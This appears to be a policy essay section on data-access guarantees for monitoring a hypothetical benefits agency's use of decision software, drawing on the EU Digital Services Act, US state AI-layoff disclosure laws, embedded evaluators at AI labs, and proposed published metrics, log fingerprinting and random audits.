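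A weakness of this arrangement is that the country being monitored runs the stations. On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a Russian naval test site near Nyonoksa killed at least five people. Over the following days, several Russian stations that might have picked up radioactive particles stopped sending data. The test-ban organization said the operators had reported communication problems, while a Russian deputy foreign minister said that sending the data was voluntary. Some of the stations soon resumed, and the interruption may have been innocent. A benefits agency would also control the data used to monitor it, so an access rule should require it to explain any gap in the data and fill it from other records.

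### Researchers and online platforms

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives some private outsiders a legal right to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It creates two routes to that data.

One route covers data that anyone can see on the platform, such as public posts. Researchers may collect or receive these data if they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep the data secure. They can work for a university or a nonprofit group. They must study "systemic risks", which include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections.

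The other route covers data that only the platform has access to. A researcher from a research organization applies to a national regulator, which vets the applicant and the project. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that access would endanger its security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides.

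The European Commission's detailed rules for this second route took effect on 29 October 2025. They require platforms to publish an overview of the data they hold, which matters because researchers can't request a dataset they don't know exists. They also allow researchers to analyse sensitive data within a secure system, without taking a copy away.

On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined the social network X €120 million in its first decision that a company had broken the act. Pingen (2025), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, lists three grounds: X's paid blue checkmark deceived users, its public archive of advertisements was unreliable, and its terms of service barred researchers from independently collecting public data. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* adds that X's own procedure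 for giving researchers access to that data was full of obstacles.

The Commission gave X 90 working days to correct the problems with researcher access and advertising. X appealed to the EU's General Court in February 2026. The act allows fines of up to 6 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, and Bloomberg Government's *Musk's X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) described X's fine as lower than expected. The delay may have mattered more to researchers than the size of the fine, because they waited almost two years for a decision after the Commission opened its investigation in December 2023. A benefits agency could automate most of its appeals in that time, so its ombudsman would need the power to order temporary access while a dispute continues.

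### Asking employers about automation

Since March 2025, New York has required employers that notify the state of mass layoffs to report whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. They tick a box and name the technology, according to the National Law Review. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Related Layoffs Test New York's Ability to Track Job Losses* (2026) reported in March that more than 160 companies, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had filed notices and that none had cited automation. Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026) repeated that result in December without a newer count.

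Automation may have played no part in these layoffs, but employers elsewhere were attributing many job cuts to AI. Giella also reports figures from Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that tracks announced job cuts. American employers attributed 54,694 cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2025 and 142,393 in the same period of 2026, or 21 percent of all cuts announced that year. These figures cover the whole country, and some companies may blame AI because investors would rather hear about new technology than falling sales. Companies have less to gain from telling a labour department the same thing, so neither number is a good measure of how many jobs AI has replaced.

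Other states have asked for more detail. Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut has required employers to disclose whether AI or other technology contributed to a mass layoff, according to Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026). A new California law covers job losses caused wholly or substantially by automation. The National Law Review's *California Amends Cal/WARN Act to Require AI and Automation Disclosures* explains that employers will have to report the number of layoffs, the tasks they will automate and the type of technology they will use. The state will publish a summary every quarter. The National Law Review says the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, while Giella gives July 2027.

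New York's legislature has also passed a broader bill, the AI Labor Information Act. Lawmakers were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it in early September 2026, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), the text of the bill, covers businesses that are publicly traded or have more than 50 employees. Each year they would have to estimate how many workers AI had displaced and how many vacancies they had left unfilled because of it, and describe any human oversight of their AI. The public would see only totals by industry, region and size of business, so a claimants' association could not use them to check a particular organization. A business that failed to report would have 90 days to correct this before facing a penalty of up to $500 a day, or $182,500 a year, which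 a large company could easily afford.

Congress is considering similar measures. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, introduced by Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley, would make companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results. Members of the House introduced their own version in June 2026. A draft of a much wider AI bill, which became public that month, would require additional disclosures when AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff.

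Under all these rules, employers judge why people lost their jobs, and outsiders can rarely show that they are wrong. Mondaq's *AI In The Empire State, Two Bills Could Create New Compliance Obligations* (2026) describes a different approach in California, which has announced a public tracker based on unemployment insurance claims. These records do not depend on what employers say about AI, although the state will probably have to infer AI's role from patterns such as which occupations lose the most jobs. A delegation agreement should likewise rely on facts that outsiders can check. For example, a benefits agency could argue for years about whether software "contributed" to its rulings, but it would struggle to hide how many officials it pays.

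### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Another approach is to give a few chosen people much deeper access. Illinois will require the largest AI developers to undergo independent audits from 2028. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

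Someone inside an organization can learn things that aren't in any published table. An embedded evaluator could check Anthropic's figures for how much of its research Claude leads, for example by asking the researchers what they had done. At the benefits agency, an evaluator could sit beside an official and see whether they read the file before approving the software's draft.

But the public would learn only what the evaluator was free to tell them. An evaluator who depends on the organization for access or pay has reasons to be tactful, and a company can withdraw a voluntary pledge when the findings become embarrassing. The Illinois audits will have a firmer basis because the law requires them, but an auditor who expects to be hired again may still hesitate to criticize a company harshly.

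The two kinds of access work better together. An auditor can check whether the agency's published figures are true, which outsiders usually can't do. If those figures show that the agency closed twice as many appeals with half the staff, outsiders can ask why the auditor found nothing wrong.

### What the benefits agency would provide

A guarantee written for the benefits agency would give summary figures to the public and more detailed records to approved monitors. No such guarantee exists, so the terms below are only a suggestion.

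| Data | What they might reveal | Who receives them |
|---|---|---|
| Decision times: the share of appeals closed within 5, 15 and 60 minutes of an official opening the file | Rulings approved without reading | Everyone |
| Volumes: appeals received, closed and waiting, by office and type of benefit | More rulings than the officials could have made | Everyone |
| Staffing: hours that officials spent on appeals | The same, when compared with volumes | Everyone |
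| Reversal rates: how often officials changed the software's draft, and how often a tribunal overturned the ruling | Officials who approve whatever they see, and poor rulings | Everyone |
| Decision log: who opened each file and when, what the software suggested, what the official changed and who signed | Who really decided | Approved monitors |

The details of these measures matter. Suppose officials spend an hour on half of the appeals and one minute on the other half. The average is just over 30 minutes, which looks like quick but honest work. The share closed within five minutes is 50 percent, which should immediately lead readers to ask whether those appeals were properly reviewed.

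A low rate of changes to the drafts is harder to interpret. If officials change one draft in a thousand, they may not be reading the files, or the software may be very good. A high rate of reversals by the tribunal would make it less likely that the software is good, but a low rate of reversals would not prove that it is, because many claimants give up before they reach a tribunal.

The log should record what happened and have no box for an official to confirm that they "reviewed" the case. Colorado's experience suggests that the parties would argue about what "reviewed" means. Sheppard reports that at an October 2026 hearing on rules for the state's automated-decision law, participants were still asking what counts as meaningful human review.

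The agency would publish the figures every quarter, within 30 days, in a file that ordinary spreadsheet software can read. If it changed a definition, it would publish the old and new versions side by side for a year, so it could not hide a sudden jump by counting differently. Approved monitors would get the log on the same schedule, with codes replacing the names of claimants and officials.

The agency would keep the log for five years. Every night it would send the ombudsman a digital fingerprint of the log, which is a short code calculated from the file. Changing even one entry would produce a different code, so the ombudsman could detect later tampering without reading any claimant's records. A fingerprint can't reveal an entry that was false from the start, but the association could check some entries against what claimants know, such as the date on their letter or whether anyone telephoned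 them.

Anyone could use the published figures. The ombudsman, not the agency, would decide who could see the log. University researchers, journalists and claimants' associations could all apply if they disclosed their funding, kept the data secure and used them only to check compliance. The associations should be eligible even though they take the claimants' side, because they have the strongest reason to spend weeks studying the records. A claimant who wanted to use the log in a lawsuit could ask the court for the relevant entries.

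Outsiders would also need protection when they collected evidence themselves. In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had criticized it, partly for collecting posts automatically in breach of X's terms of service. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, after the group had spent about eight months defending itself. A small claimants' association might give up sooner. The agreement should bar the agency from suing or blocking people who collect public information or letters that claimants have chosen to share. It would not protect anyone who broke into the agency's computers, overloaded its website or published a claimant's personal details.

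### Privacy, secrecy, security and gaming

Claimants have the most obvious reason to object, because an appeal may concern an illness or a family breakdown. Publishing totals instead of individual cases protects them fairly well, but small totals can still identify people. If only one person in a town appealed over a rare disability benefit, neighbours could learn from the table whether that person had won. The agency could withhold any number below ten. It would sometimes have to withhold a second number too, or readers could work out the missing one by subtracting the others from the total.

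This makes small lapses harder to find. An office that closes eight such appeals a quarter would be left out of the quarterly tables and appear only in an annual one, with 32 cases. Software could decide those appeals for a year before outsiders saw any sign of it in the published figures. The agency might also divide its figures into categories so small that it could withhold most of them, so the ombudsman should approve the categories.

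The company that supplies the software may object that the log reveals how its product works. Most of the published figures concern the agency's staff and appeals, so trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold them. The objection is stronger for the software's drafts, because a competitor with thousands of them could learn a lot about the product. Approved monitors could read the drafts on a secure system without taking copies, as researchers can under the EU's rules. But fewer people would see the evidence. A welfare adviser who has read hundreds of these letters might recognize a machine's mistake that a university statistician would miss. Readers also couldn't check a monitor's conclusions themselves, as they can when an analyst publishes a satellite picture.

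Security is a good reason for some delay. If current figures showed that officials closed one type of claim within minutes, fraudsters would know where to send false ones. A delay would let the agency correct the weakness before publishing, but it would also let a violation continue for longer. Suppose the agency closes 50,000 appeals a year and starts letting software decide them all on the first day of a quarter. If the agency had to publish the figures 30 days after the quarter ended, the software would decide about 16,700 appeals before they came out. If the agency could wait six months after the quarter ended, the software would decide 37,500. Any longer suspension should need the ombudsman's approval and have an end date, which the 2026 restrictions on satellite pictures lacked.

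Officials and managers will also adapt to what the agency publishes. England had a target for hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer emergency patients within four hours, and unusually many patients left the department in the last few minutes before the deadline. An official at the benefits agency could open a file, go to lunch and approve the draft an hour later. Managers could relabel the quickest cases as "enquiries" to avoid counting them as appeals.

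Random audits would make this riskier. An auditor would choose closed cases without warning, examine the full records and question the officials who signed the rulings. If software decided 5 percent of all appeals, a random sample of 60 would include at least one such case 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If it decided only 1 percent, the chance would fall to 45 percent, and the auditor would need about 300 cases for a 95 percent chance. These figures assume that the auditor recognizes every case that an official didn't read. If the auditor recognizes only half of them, the chance of catching the 5 percent violation with 60 cases falls to 78 percent.

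An auditor could also test the officials by giving them invented appeals in which the software's draft contains an obvious mistake. Airport security services similarly project images of weapons onto their staff's X-ray screens. Suppose an official who reads the file notices the mistake 90 percent of the time, and one who doesn't read it never does. If officials skip one file in five, they will catch about 72 of 100 mistakes instead of 90, a difference too large to be chance. With only ten test cases, they would catch about seven instead of nine, which could easily be chance. A hundred invented appeals would take up to a hundred hours of the officials' time and delay real claimants.
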